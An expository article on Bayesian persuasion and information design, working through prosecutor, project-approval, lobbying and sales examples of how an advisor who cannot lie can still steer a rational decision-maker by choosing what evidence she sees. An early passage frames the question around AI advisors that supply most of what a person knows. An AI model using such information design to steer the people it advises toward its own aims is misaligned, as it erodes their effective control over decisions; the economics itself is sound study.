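# Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design: How Advisors Steer Decision-Makers Who Keep the Final Say

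## Advisors, decision-makers and beliefs

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about how one party can change another party's decision by controlling what she learns. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which showed that an informant can still get a fully rational person to do what he wants, within calculable limits, even when she knows that he picks the information to suit himself. Economists also call the subject information design, mostly when there are several decision-makers or when the party choosing the information is a social planner.

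Suppose an official approves or rejects public projects, and nobody can overrule her. She has no time to visit sites or read engineering reports, so all she knows about a project comes from a file prepared by her advisor, who wants her to approve everything. She has formal authority, meaning the right to decide. Her effective authority, meaning her actual control over what happens, depends on how much the choice of what goes into the file determines her decision.

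Officials have always depended on their staff, so the question is old. AI advisors raise it again because a single system may gather, select and phrase the information on a matter, and so supply most of what a person knows about it. Someone who asks one assistant for everything is less likely to notice an omission than someone who can consult three departments and a newspaper.

### Three ways to influence a choice

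Kamenica's (2019) survey, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, starts from the usual premise in economics that behaviour depends on preferences, technology and information. Anyone who wants to change another person's behaviour can therefore try to change any of the three.

The advisor could change the official's incentives by offering her a payment for each approval or threatening her if she refuses. He could also change the technology, meaning what is feasible or easy for her, say by handing her approval forms already filled in. Kamenica's example of a change in technology is teaching drivers to open the car door with the hand further from it, which turns their bodies so that they see a cyclist coming. The remaining way to influence behaviour is to provide information, which is what persuasion means here.

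Real advisors combine these methods, and Kamenica thinks the best combination is a promising subject for research. The basic model excludes the first two, and Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the advisor make payments or change the decision-maker's payoffs in any other way. This isolates the case of interest, an advisor who has no money, no threats and no right to decide. In information design, the designer takes the rules of the game as given and chooses what people know, whereas in mechanism design, an older field of economics, the designer takes what people know as given and chooses the rules.

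### States, messages and information policies

The *state* is the unknown fact that the best action depends on, which in the official's case is whether the project is good or bad. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each state before she hears from the advisor. Suppose 30% of the projects that reach her desk are good, and she and the advisor both know this. Her prior for "good" is then 0.3. Her *posterior* is the probability she gives each state after she hears from him.

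The decision-maker chooses by *expected utility*. For each action, she multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a right decision (approving a good project or rejecting a bad one) is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. The advisor gets 1 if she approves and 0 if she rejects, whether the project is good or bad. If she believes with probability p that the project is good, approving is worth p to her and rejecting is worth 1 − p, so she approves once p reaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the advisor prefers. Her prior is 0.3, which makes rejecting worth 0.7 and approving 0.3, so without further information she rejects. Rejecting is therefore her *default action*.

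The advisor chooses an *information policy*, a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each *message* the official might see. One such policy is to commission a review that praises 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The word "favourable" at the top of a file is a message. Economics papers call the policy a "signal" and the message a "signal realization", which makes the papers easy to misread. A policy need not consist of words. Kamenica's examples include a school's rule for turning ability into grades and how predictably police place speed traps.

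The advisor does not have to know the state either. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who does not know what is wrong with a patient but can choose the diagnostic test, and therefore how precise the result will be.

Events in the basic model run in this order:

1. The advisor chooses an information policy.
2. The decision-maker sees which policy he has chosen.
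3. Chance settles the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
4. The policy produces a message, with the probabilities it sets for that state.
5. The decision-maker sees the message and updates her belief.
6. She acts.

The results depend on both of the first two steps. The advisor commits to a review before he knows the state, and the official knows exactly what sort of review the advisor has ordered. Many real advisors meet neither condition.

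Other apparent gaps between the model and real life matter less. The model allows for an investigator who orders a second test after seeing the result of the first, because the advisor can write that contingent plan ("if the first test comes back unclear, run another") into his policy at the start. It also doesn't require a review that could reveal the full truth about a project, because Kamenica redefines the state as the result of the most informative review that anyone could actually carry out.

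### Bayes' rule

Suppose the advisor commissions the review described above, the one that praises 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. In a run of 100 projects, the results come out on average like this:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good projects | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Bad projects | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

When the official sees a favourable review, she knows that she is looking at one of 38 such files, and that 24 of them concern good projects. Her posterior is 24/38, or about 63%. After an unfavourable review it is 6/62, or about 10%. Bayes' rule is this count written in probabilities:

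$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{favourable}) = \frac{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{good}) \times P(\text{good})}{P(\text{favourable})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The official approves a project when she believes it has a 63% chance of being good and rejects it when she believes the chance is 10%. She approves 38 projects in 100, though only 30 of the 100 are good.

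The same rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds on a project's being good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad, so a prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The *likelihood ratio* of a message is the probability of that message if the project is good, divided by its probability if the project is bad. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

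A favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. It turns odds of 3 to 7 into odds of 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or 63% again. An unfavourable review has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and gives odds of 3 to 28, a probability of about 10%.

Odds also make it easy to see how strong a message must be. The official approves at even odds, so starting from 3 to 7 she needs a message with a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3, or about 2.3. How enthusiastic the advisor sounds makes no difference. If he marks every file "favourable", the word is equally likely on a good project and a bad one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief stays at 30%. The same word can therefore raise her belief to 63% or leave it unchanged, depending on the advisor's policy, which is why it matters that she knows the policy.

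Likelihood ratios multiply when messages are independent given the state, meaning that once the state is known, one message gives no further information about the other. Two independent favourable reviews have a joint ratio of 16 and raise the official's odds to 48 to 7, or a probability of 87%. If the second review merely copies the first, it adds no information, and the correct probability is still 63%.

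In the table, the official's belief rises to 63% in 38 cases out of 100 and falls to 10% in the other 62. Weighted by how often she holds each, these posteriors average 30%, exactly her prior. Someone who updates correctly cannot predict that her belief will rise or fall on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes-plausible* if its average equals the prior. The advisor therefore cannot raise the official's average belief, but he can influence how her posteriors are distributed around it.

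### Choosing what evidence exists

The advisor can do all this without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he can neither distort nor conceal a result once he has it. Their main example is a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation to the judge, but decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. Everything he reports is true, but he influences the judge by choosing what to investigate, and so which facts anyone learns. Kamenica notes that American law comes close to the assumption of full disclosure. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and they will gladly disclose unfavourable evidence anyway.

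Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, studied this kind of power when the person who has it holds no private information. A committee chair can ask for another reference letter or call the vote. A newspaper can keep its reporters in a foreign country or bring them home. In both cases everyone sees the evidence at the same time, and the chair or newspaper controls only when to stop gathering it.

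Brocas and Carrillo's mechanism can be applied to the approval example. Suppose the advisor requests pieces of evidence one at a time while the official watches, and each piece is correct 60% of the time. Each favourable piece multiplies her odds that the project is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each unfavourable piece divides them by 1.5, so her belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. Two more favourable pieces than unfavourable ones leave her at 49%, and three more take her to 59%. The advisor keeps requesting evidence until he has a surplus of three, then stops and asks her to approve. He is certain to reach that surplus eventually if the project is good, and has about a 30% chance of reaching it if the project is bad. She therefore approves about 51% of projects, even though she knows throughout that 70% of them are bad. The calculation assumes that evidence is free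 and unlimited, which Brocas and Carrillo also assume and call unrealistic. The advisor would do less well if he were limited to ten pieces.

Choosing not to gather evidence differs from hiding evidence already found. Suppose the advisor has a result that the official could verify, and he withholds it. If she knows he has it, she can infer that it is bad news, because he would have shown her anything good. Brocas and Carrillo take this argument from earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, and under its assumptions the advisor gains nothing by withholding the result. When he instead stops gathering evidence, he knows no more than she does, so his stopping tells her nothing about the project beyond what she has already seen.

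Evidence can also stay vague because someone has grouped unlike things together. Rayo and Segal (2009), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, consider an internet platform that shows advertisements to users who cannot be fooled systematically. Some ads are useful to the user but earn the platform little, while others are less useful but earn it more. Suppose two ads appear equally often. One has a relevance of 0.8 and earns 1 per click, the other has a relevance of 0.2 and earns 5, and users click at a rate equal to the relevance they expect. If the platform labels the ads honestly, users click on the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the platform earns an average of 0.9 per ad shown. If it makes the two look alike, users correctly expect an average relevance of 0.5 and click on both half the time. Total clicks stay the same, but more of them go to the profitable ad,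 so the platform earns 1.5 per ad shown. Users are worse off than with honest labels, even though their beliefs are accurate.

### Where the theory came from

The mathematics predates its application to advice. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, developed it in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. Sorin, reviewing *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, the book that finally published the reports in 1995, recalls that they had been hard to obtain. They concern two players who play the same game repeatedly when only one of them knows which game it is, so that whenever he acts on his knowledge he gives some of it away. Renault (2018), in a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with two equally likely states. Revealing the state or ignoring what he knows guarantees the informed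 player nothing in the long run. If his moves depend only loosely on the state, so that his opponent's belief goes from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, he can guarantee an average of 1 per round. Economists studied influence later. Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, analysed control over a flow of public evidence with two possible states, and Rayo and Segal's work on disclosure appeared in its final form in 2010. A year later Kamenica and Gentzkow gave a general treatment, for any set of actions and any preferences on either side, and acknowledged that Aumann and Maschler had used very similar methods. Bergemann and Morris have since included the case of one advisor and one decision-maker in a wider theory, in which a designer with no power over outcomes informs many people who also react to one another. They also use the same mathematics when there is no actual designer,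 to work out the whole range of behaviour that could arise in a given situation, whatever the people in it know.

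## How an advisor can steer a rational decision-maker

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate their theory with a prosecutor and a judge, using the same numbers as the approval example. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants just verdicts and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

The judge sees which investigation the prosecutor has chosen, and the prosecutor must report its result in full. According to an appendix to *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026), both parties in this model know the prior, each other's payoffs and the chosen policy, and the only thing the judge doesn't know is the state. She can therefore calculate how far to trust the prosecutor without having to learn it from experience.

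### Convicting 60% when 30% are guilty

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acts on her prior and acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants.

The perfect investigation leaves her surer than she needs to be. She would convict at 50%, yet she is certain that everyone she convicts is guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that still incriminates every guilty defendant but also incriminates some innocent ones. Call the share of innocent defendants it incriminates x. When the judge sees an incriminating result, Bayes' rule gives

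$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + x \times 0.7}$$

The judge convicts if the probability of guilt given an incriminating result is at least 0.5, which requires 0.3 ≥ 0.7x, or x ≤ 3/7, where x is the share of innocent defendants the investigation incriminates. The prosecutor wants x as large as possible, so he picks 3/7, and the investigation clears the other 4/7 of innocent defendants. An incriminating result then turns up in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants. She knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions, but she still convicts because an incriminating result makes guilt as likely as not.

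The official who approves or rejects projects faces the same problem with different labels. Her advisor's best review recommends approval for every good project and for 3/7 of the bad ones. In 100 projects:

| | "Approve" | "Reject" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good projects | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Bad projects | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

She approves nothing with no review, 30 projects with a perfectly accurate one, and 60 with this one. She also makes 30 mistakes, as many as if she had rejected every file unread. The cruder review in the previous section, which praised 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, led to only 38 approvals.

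The figure of 60 hardly depends on her saying yes at exactly 50%. If she insisted on slightly more, the advisor could let through 29 bad projects instead of 30. Her belief after a recommendation to approve would then be 30/59, or about 51%, and he would still get 59 approvals. The theory depends much more on the assumption that a review with the right error rates exists. In the 2009 working-paper version, Kamenica and Gentzkow say explicitly that the prosecutor can choose any investigation whatsoever. An advisor who has to pick from three standard reports will usually fall short of 60.

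### Which beliefs an advisor can produce

If the official updates correctly, her posteriors average to her prior of 30%, whatever the advisor does. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the advisor can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior by choosing the right information policy. This averaging requirement, called Bayes-plausibility, is therefore the only limit on what he can make her believe.

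An example with files illustrates the proof. Suppose the advisor has 100 project files, 30 good and 70 bad, and wants the official to believe a project is 60% likely to be good a quarter of the time and 20% likely the rest of the time. These beliefs average 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, which matches the share of good projects, so the plan is Bayes-plausible. He puts 15 good files and 10 bad ones in a small pile, which leaves 15 good and 60 bad in a large one. If he tells her only which pile a file comes from, she believes 60% for the small pile and 20% for the large one. The plan works because the two piles together use exactly the files he has. A plan whose posteriors averaged 40% would need 40 good files, and he has only 30.

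The general recipe does the same with probabilities. For each message m and each state, the advisor sets

$$P(m \mid \text{state}) = \frac{(\text{intended posterior of that state after } m) \times (\text{intended frequency of } m)}{\text{prior of that state}}$$

For the 60% message, this gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.25/0.3 = 1/2 for good projects and 0.4 × 0.25/0.7 = 1/7 for bad ones. The message probabilities add up to 1 in each state because the intended posteriors average to the prior. Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities returns the intended posteriors.

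This determines how strong a belief he can produce and how often. He can make the official 90% confident in a project in at most a third of cases, since 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and certain in at most 30%.

### Recommendations that she will follow

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an advisor loses nothing by sending only a recommended action instead of a long report, a grade or graphs, provided he chooses his recommendations by a rule that makes the decision-maker always want to follow them.

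Suppose an advisor's reviews use the grades A to E, and the official approves after A or B and rejects after C, D or E. Now suppose he writes only "approve" in place of A or B, and "reject" in place of the other grades. When she reads "approve", she knows the grade would have been A or B. Approving was her best action in either case, so it is still her best action when she doesn't know which grade it was. The same goes for "reject". He tells her less, but she takes the same action on every project as before, so his payoff doesn't change.

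The recommendation must satisfy an *obedience constraint*: on hearing it, she must prefer following it to doing anything else. Let g be the probability that the advisor recommends approval when the project is good, and b the probability that he recommends it when the project is bad. She obeys "approve" if good projects make up at least half of those he recommends:

$$0.3\,g \ge 0.7\,b$$

She obeys "reject" if at least half of the projects he recommends rejecting are bad, or 0.7(1 − b) ≥ 0.3(1 − g). This holds whenever the first inequality does. The advisor maximises the share of projects approved, 0.3g + 0.7b. He sets g = 1 and b = 3/7, the highest value the first inequality then allows.

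In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the firm gains 0.55 by investing in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, so without more information it doesn't invest. If the government recommends investment always in good conditions and 55% of the time in bad ones, the firm invests 77.5% of the time. The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so finding the best policy is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. This is routine only when the possible states can be listed, and their number grows exponentially with the number of separately uncertain facts. Kamenica reports a proof by Dughmi and Xu that computing the advisor's maximum payoff is very hard in general. Dughmi and Xu also found a fast method that comes close to the maximum, if the decision-maker will accept recommendations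 that are very slightly worse for her than her best action.

### The concave closure

With only two states, the advisor can find his best policy by drawing a graph. The horizontal axis is the official's belief p that a project is good, from 0 to 1. The vertical axis is the advisor's expected payoff when she holds that belief. In the approval example, the payoff is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 when p is 0.5 or higher.

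A policy with two messages produces two possible posteriors. If we plot the advisor's payoff at each posterior and join the two points with a straight line, the line's height at the prior of 0.3 is her average payoff, because the weights that average the posteriors to 0.3 also average the payoffs. For the perfectly accurate review, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and has a height of 0.3 at the prior. For the 80/20 review, it runs from about (0.10, 0) to (0.63, 1) and has a height of 0.38. The advisor wants the policy whose line is highest at the prior.

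The *concave closure* of the payoff gives the answer for every prior at once. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it, as with a hill or a flat roof. The concave closure is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff everywhere, and one can picture it as a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. In the approval example the string runs straight from (0, 0) to the corner of the step at (0.5, 1), and then along the top:

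$$V(p) = \begin{cases} 2p & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

At the prior of 0.3, V(0.3) = 0.6, so the advisor can get approval in at most 60% of cases. The straight segment of V above 0.3 runs from 0 to 0.5, and these endpoints are his best posteriors. The posteriors must average to the prior, so the decision-maker's belief is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. The file recipe then turns these two beliefs back into the review with the 3/7 probability.

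The line 2p also shows that no policy can do better, however many messages it uses. The line lies on or above the advisor's payoff at every belief, so his average payoff cannot exceed the average of 2p, which is always 0.6 because p must average 0.3. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) turns this check into a general method and interprets the values at the ends of the line as prices, here 2 for a good project and 0 for a bad one. Each good file makes two approvals possible, its own and that of one bad file, while a bad file alone makes none possible. Thirty good files therefore yield 60 approvals. To reach that total, the advisor may use only beliefs at which his payoff touches the line. These are 0 and 0.5, so the best pair of posteriors is unique. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that the optimal outcome is unique in all but exceptional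 persuasion problems.

The same graph shows the share of projects the advisor can get approved at other priors. If the official thought 10% of projects were good, the advisor could get 20% approved, and if she thought 45% were good, he could get 90% approved. If she thought at least 50% were good, she would approve everything without his advice.

### When the advisor gains, and when he stays silent

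The advisor gains from persuasion whenever the concave closure lies above his payoff at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that needs no graph. The advisor cannot gain unless there is some information he would want to share, meaning a belief he would rather she acted on than her prior. If there is such information, he is sure to gain as long as her default action beats her other options by a clear margin.

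To see why, suppose the advisor picks out two good projects and two bad ones and recommends all four. The official believes each has a 50% chance of being good, so she approves them. The other 96 files now contain 28 good projects, so her belief about them slips from 30% to about 29%, and she still rejects them. The advisor has gained four approvals and lost nothing. He can repeat this until he runs out of good files, for a total of 60 approvals. The margin matters because it lets him lower her belief slightly without changing her action. When she has a finite number of actions, she nearly always has such a margin, since she is indifferent between actions only at isolated beliefs. With a very large number of actions, the gain can be tiny.

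How much the advisor tells the decision-maker depends on how his payoff varies with her beliefs. If the payoff curve is concave, a straight line between any two of its points lies on or below the curve, so spreading out her beliefs never helps him and silence is optimal. If the curve is convex, such lines lie on or above it, and he does best by spreading her beliefs as far as possible, which means full disclosure.

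Which case the official faces depends on her advisor's aims. An ally gets 1 whenever she decides correctly, so his expected payoff is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V shape with its lowest point at 0.5. Because this payoff is convex, he tells her everything. A saboteur gets 1 whenever she decides wrongly, so his expected payoff is the smaller of p and 1 − p, an upside-down V. Because this payoff is concave, he tells her nothing and settles for the 30 good projects she rejects by default. She would interpret any message from him correctly, so anything he revealed could only help her. An advisor who always wants approval does best by telling her part of the truth.

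A convex payoff is sufficient for full disclosure to be optimal, but not necessary. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that, with two states, full disclosure is optimal exactly when the advisor's payoff never rises above the straight line between its values at the two certainties. Suppose the official would approve a small pilot, worth 0.4 to the advisor, if she were at least 50% sure, and the whole project, worth 1 to him, only if she were certain. His payoff rises in steps, so it isn't convex, but it never rises above the line, so he reveals everything.

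Kamenica and Gentzkow find that an advisor may say less as his aims move closer to the decision-maker's. If the official became keener on projects and approved at 25%, an advisor who wants everything approved would have no reason to tell her anything.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives an example in which a lobbyist funds either a fully revealing study or no study at all. A politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match what the facts call for. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average, with weight α on what the facts call for and the rest on a fixed target above 1. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and their ideal. The lobbyist funds the fully revealing study if α is more than 1/2 and funds none if α is less than 1/2.

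Suppose the right policy given the facts is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the lobbyist's target is 2. When α is 0.25, his ideal policy is 1.5 or 1.75, so he wants a high policy almost regardless of the facts. Without a study, the politician chooses 0.5 and his average loss is 1.28. With a revealing study, she chooses 0 or 1 and his average loss rises to 1.41, because squaring the distance from his ideal makes a policy of 0 especially bad for him. When α is 0.75, his ideal follows the facts more closely, and a revealing study cuts his average loss from 0.28 to 0.16. Moving the target from 2 to 10 would raise all his losses without changing whether he prefers a revealing study to none.

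In this example no lobbyist funds a slanted study, although industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest three explanations: the intended audience isn't fully rational, lobbyists can't commit to reporting honestly, or their payoffs differ from the ones assumed here. The approval example shows that the third is possible, since an advisor whose audience faces a yes-or-no decision wants a slanted review even when that audience is fully rational.

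### Certain when she refuses, torn when she agrees

In the approval example, the official is certain that a project is bad whenever she rejects it, and indifferent between approving and rejecting whenever she approves it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold well beyond this example.

Under an optimal policy, when the decision-maker takes the action the advisor likes least, she is certain that it is the right one for her. For example, suppose an advisor who wants projects approved recommended rejecting a few good ones. He could recommend approving them instead, which would win him more approvals and make her more willing to follow a recommendation to approve. An optimal policy therefore recommends rejecting only bad projects.

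She is indifferent between approving and rejecting for a similar reason. If she strictly preferred to approve after a recommendation, the advisor could recommend a few more bad projects without changing her mind, so any confidence beyond what she needs is wasted from his point of view. The advisor in the previous section, who gathered evidence piece by piece and stopped when it suited him, got only 51% of projects approved because his last piece of evidence raised her belief to 59%, when 50% would have been enough.

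Together, the two properties mean that an advisor using his best policy does not want to reopen a case after seeing the result. He already has what he wants if the result is "approve", and a "reject" result means the project is certainly bad, so no further test could get it approved.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in sales. A consumer buys a product if she expects it to suit her better than her alternative, and the firm decides what she can learn from a trial. Suppose the product's value to different consumers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the alternative is worth 0.7. Without a trial, everyone expects a value of 0.5 and nobody buys. With a trial that reveals the exact value, the 30% who value the product above 0.7 buy it. The firm's best trial reveals only whether the value is above or below 0.4. The 60% above 0.4 then expect an average value of 0.7, which is just enough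 for them to buy, while the other 40% learn that the product isn't for them. Similarly, a car salesman who warns some customers off a model makes the rest more willing to buy it.

Kamenica stresses that when there is a whole range of possible values, a graph of the firm's payoff against the value the consumer expects gives only an upper limit on that payoff. In this example, stretching the string over the graph gives sales of 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The firm could reach 71% only if every consumer who doesn't buy valued the product at exactly 0, and hardly anyone does.

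The advisor can be sure of leaving the decision-maker torn only if he knows her threshold. Suppose the official's threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 60%, and the advisor doesn't know which. If he aims for 50%, he recommends 60 projects in 100, but she approves them only half the time, for an average of 30. If he aims for 60%, he recommends 50 and she approves them all. He therefore aims for 60%, and an official whose threshold is 50% isn't torn, because the recommended projects exceed it.

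### Where persuasion fails

The advisor has power in the approval example because the decision-maker approves the project once her confidence in it reaches a threshold of 50%. Bad news doesn't hurt him, because she was going to reject the project anyway, and good news only has to raise her confidence to that threshold.

Without the threshold, the advisor loses his power. Suppose the official can fund part of a project, and gives each one a share of its requested budget equal to the probability that it is good. This is her best choice if her loss grows with the square of her error. The advisor wants as much money as possible. If he stays silent, all 100 projects get 30% of their budgets, which adds up to 30 full budgets. Under a perfectly accurate review, 30 projects get their full budgets and the rest get nothing. Under the review that won 60 approvals, 60 projects now get half their budgets,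 which again adds up to 30. No review can change her average belief of 30%, so none can change total spending, which is proportional to belief. His payoff is a linear function of her belief, so it equals its own concave closure.

The advisor also has less influence if the decision-maker already knows more. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) considers a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing her money from a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Suppose she gains 0.9 by staying if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent. Without any news, she withdraws. If she has no information of her own, the regulator can design a stress test that leads her to stay whenever the bank is solvent and to withdraw only 10% of the time when it is insolvent.

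If she also has her own source that is right 70% of the time, and the regulator can see the information she gets from it, the lowest rate at which he can get her to leave insolvent banks without ever leaving a solvent one rises to 43%. If her source is right 82.5% of the time, that rate is 67%. If she already knows whether the bank is solvent, she leaves every insolvent bank, and nothing the regulator publishes changes her decision.

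## What the decision-maker gains from a biased advisor

An official who knows her advisor's information policy and updates correctly does at least as well on average, measured by her own payoff, as she would by relying on her prior alone, however biased he is. This holds even if she approves 60 projects in 100 knowing that only 30 are good. But she may do no better, and she often doesn't when the advisor can choose any policy.

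### Why the advice cannot hurt her on average

The official can always ignore her advisor and take her default action. If she did that after every message, her average payoff would be the same as without him. Instead, she takes the action that looks best after each message. Given what she then believes, that action is at least as good as the default, so her average payoff over all messages is at least as high as it would be without him.

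In symbols, let u(x) be her payoff from action x, d her default action and P(m) the probability of message m. E stands for the average she expects, given what she knows:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_x E[u(x)\mid m] \;\ge\; \sum_m P(m)\,E[u(d)\mid m] \;=\; E[u(d)]$$

The inequality holds for each message because she can always choose the default action d. The equality holds because her posteriors average to her prior, so her expected payoff from any fixed action averages to its value under her prior. If d is still among her best actions after every message, the two sides are equal, so she gains from the advice only if some message makes her strictly prefer a different action.

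Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience in practice, the audience may not be fully rational. People who misjudge evidence can lose even when they know the advisor's policy. The audience may also be rational but wrong about the policy. Suppose the official thinks her advisor praises 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, but he marks every file "favourable". She then approves all 100 projects and is right about 30.

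The guarantee holds only on average, and 30 of the 60 projects she approves are bad ones that she would have rejected on her own. It also means only that she does no worse on average than she would with the prior alone. If the advisor replaced an engineer whose reports were always accurate, the decision-maker would go from 100 right decisions in 100 to 70. The guarantee would still hold, because she would also have got 70 right with no reports.

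It also doesn't cover anyone else's payoff. *Persuasion and Welfare* (2021) works out what information policies can do for the different types of people in a population. Finding each type's best and worst outcomes separately isn't enough, because Bayes' rule links what one type gets to what the others get. In one of the paper's examples, every policy leaves every type at least as well off as full disclosure would. Something similar holds for the applicants in the approval example. Those with good projects win approval under either full disclosure or the advisor's best policy, while those with bad projects have no chance under full disclosure and a 3/7 chance under the advisor's policy. Full disclosure, which is best for the official, is therefore the worse of the two policies for the applicants.

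### Seventy right decisions in a hundred

In the approval example, the guarantee amounts to very little:

| | Good projects approved (of 30) | Bad projects approved (of 70) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The advisor's best policy | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Under the advisor's policy, the official approves 30 bad projects instead of rejecting 30 good ones. When he recommends approval, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting. When he recommends rejection, she would have rejected the project anyway. She would therefore do just as well by ignoring him and rejecting every project.

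The decision-maker still gains nothing from the advice if one mistake is worse for her than the other. Suppose she loses 3 when she approves a bad project and 1 when she rejects a good one. She then approves only if she is at least 75% sure the project is good, so the advisor recommends the 30 good projects and only 10 bad ones. She loses 10 × 3 = 30 by following the recommendations, the same as she would lose by rejecting all 30 good projects.

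The consumer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sales example is in the same position. Without a trial she takes the alternative, which is worth 0.7. A trial that revealed the product's exact value would raise her average payoff to 0.745. The firm's best trial leaves her average at exactly 0.7, so the firm takes all the benefit of the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this result depends on letting the firm choose any possible trial.

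The official also benefits if her advisor is clumsy or poorly informed about her. With the cruder review that praised 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, she approves 24 good projects and rejects 56 bad ones, so she is right 80% of the time. She is also right 80% of the time if her threshold is 50% but the advisor, unsure of it, aims for 60% and recommends only 20 bad projects along with the 30 good ones. In both cases she benefits because his recommendation leaves her more confident than she needs to be to approve.

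### Every outcome that some policy can produce

Bergemann and Morris split the advisor's problem into two steps. They first work out everything that information could lead the decision-maker to do, then ask which of these outcomes the advisor would choose. The first step doesn't depend on the advisor's aims, so its result is the same whatever his bias.

They describe behaviour by a *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. If we treat the rule as a source of recommendations, the obedience constraints for one decision-maker with no information of her own are that, for every recommended action x and every alternative y:

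$$\sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,r(x\mid\omega)\,u(x,\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,r(x\mid\omega)\,u(y,\omega)$$

Here P(ω) is the prior probability of state ω, and r(x | ω) is the probability that the rule recommends x in that state. The left side adds up her payoff from obeying whenever she hears x, and the right side adds up what she would get by switching to y instead.

Bergemann and Morris call a decision rule that satisfies all these constraints a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. They prove that these are exactly the decision rules that an information policy can produce. The concept extends Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which several players know the state, a mediator privately tells each of them what to do, and none of them wants to disobey.

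As Kamenica notes, the set of these equilibria also gives predictions that hold whatever information the people involved have. Suppose an auditor has never seen the official's files but finds that she approved all 30 good projects and 45 of the 70 bad ones. A Bayesian official with her prior and payoffs would not have done that under any information policy. Either she is misjudging the evidence, or the auditor is wrong about her payoffs or her prior.

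For the approval example, the whole set fits on a simple graph. Let a be the chance that the official approves a good project and b the chance that she approves a bad one. The only obedience constraint that matters here is the one on recommendations to approve, 0.3a ≥ 0.7b, which gives

$$b \le \tfrac{3}{7}\,a$$

Since a cannot exceed 1 and b cannot fall below 0, the possible outcomes form a triangle. At the corner a = 0, b = 0, she approves nothing, as she would if the advisor stayed silent. Full disclosure gives the corner a = 1, b = 0, and the advisor's best policy gives a = 1, b = 3/7.

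The advisor can reach any other point in the triangle by mixing the policies at the corners. To match the 80/20 review, for example, he automatically recommends rejection for a random 1/5 of the files, applies full disclosure to another 1/3 and uses his best policy on the remaining 7/15. He passes on each recommendation without saying which policy produced it.

The official's accuracy, meaning the share of her decisions that are right, is

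$$0.3a + 0.7(1-b) = 0.7 + (0.3a - 0.7b)$$

The obedience constraint requires the last bracket to be zero or more, so in this example it is the same condition as the no-harm guarantee. The advisor can produce any pattern of approvals that leaves the decision-maker right at least 70% of the time.

Along the sloping edge of the triangle, where b = 3a/7, the bracket is exactly zero. Every point on that edge leaves her right 70% of the time:

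| a | b | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Total approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 1/7 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
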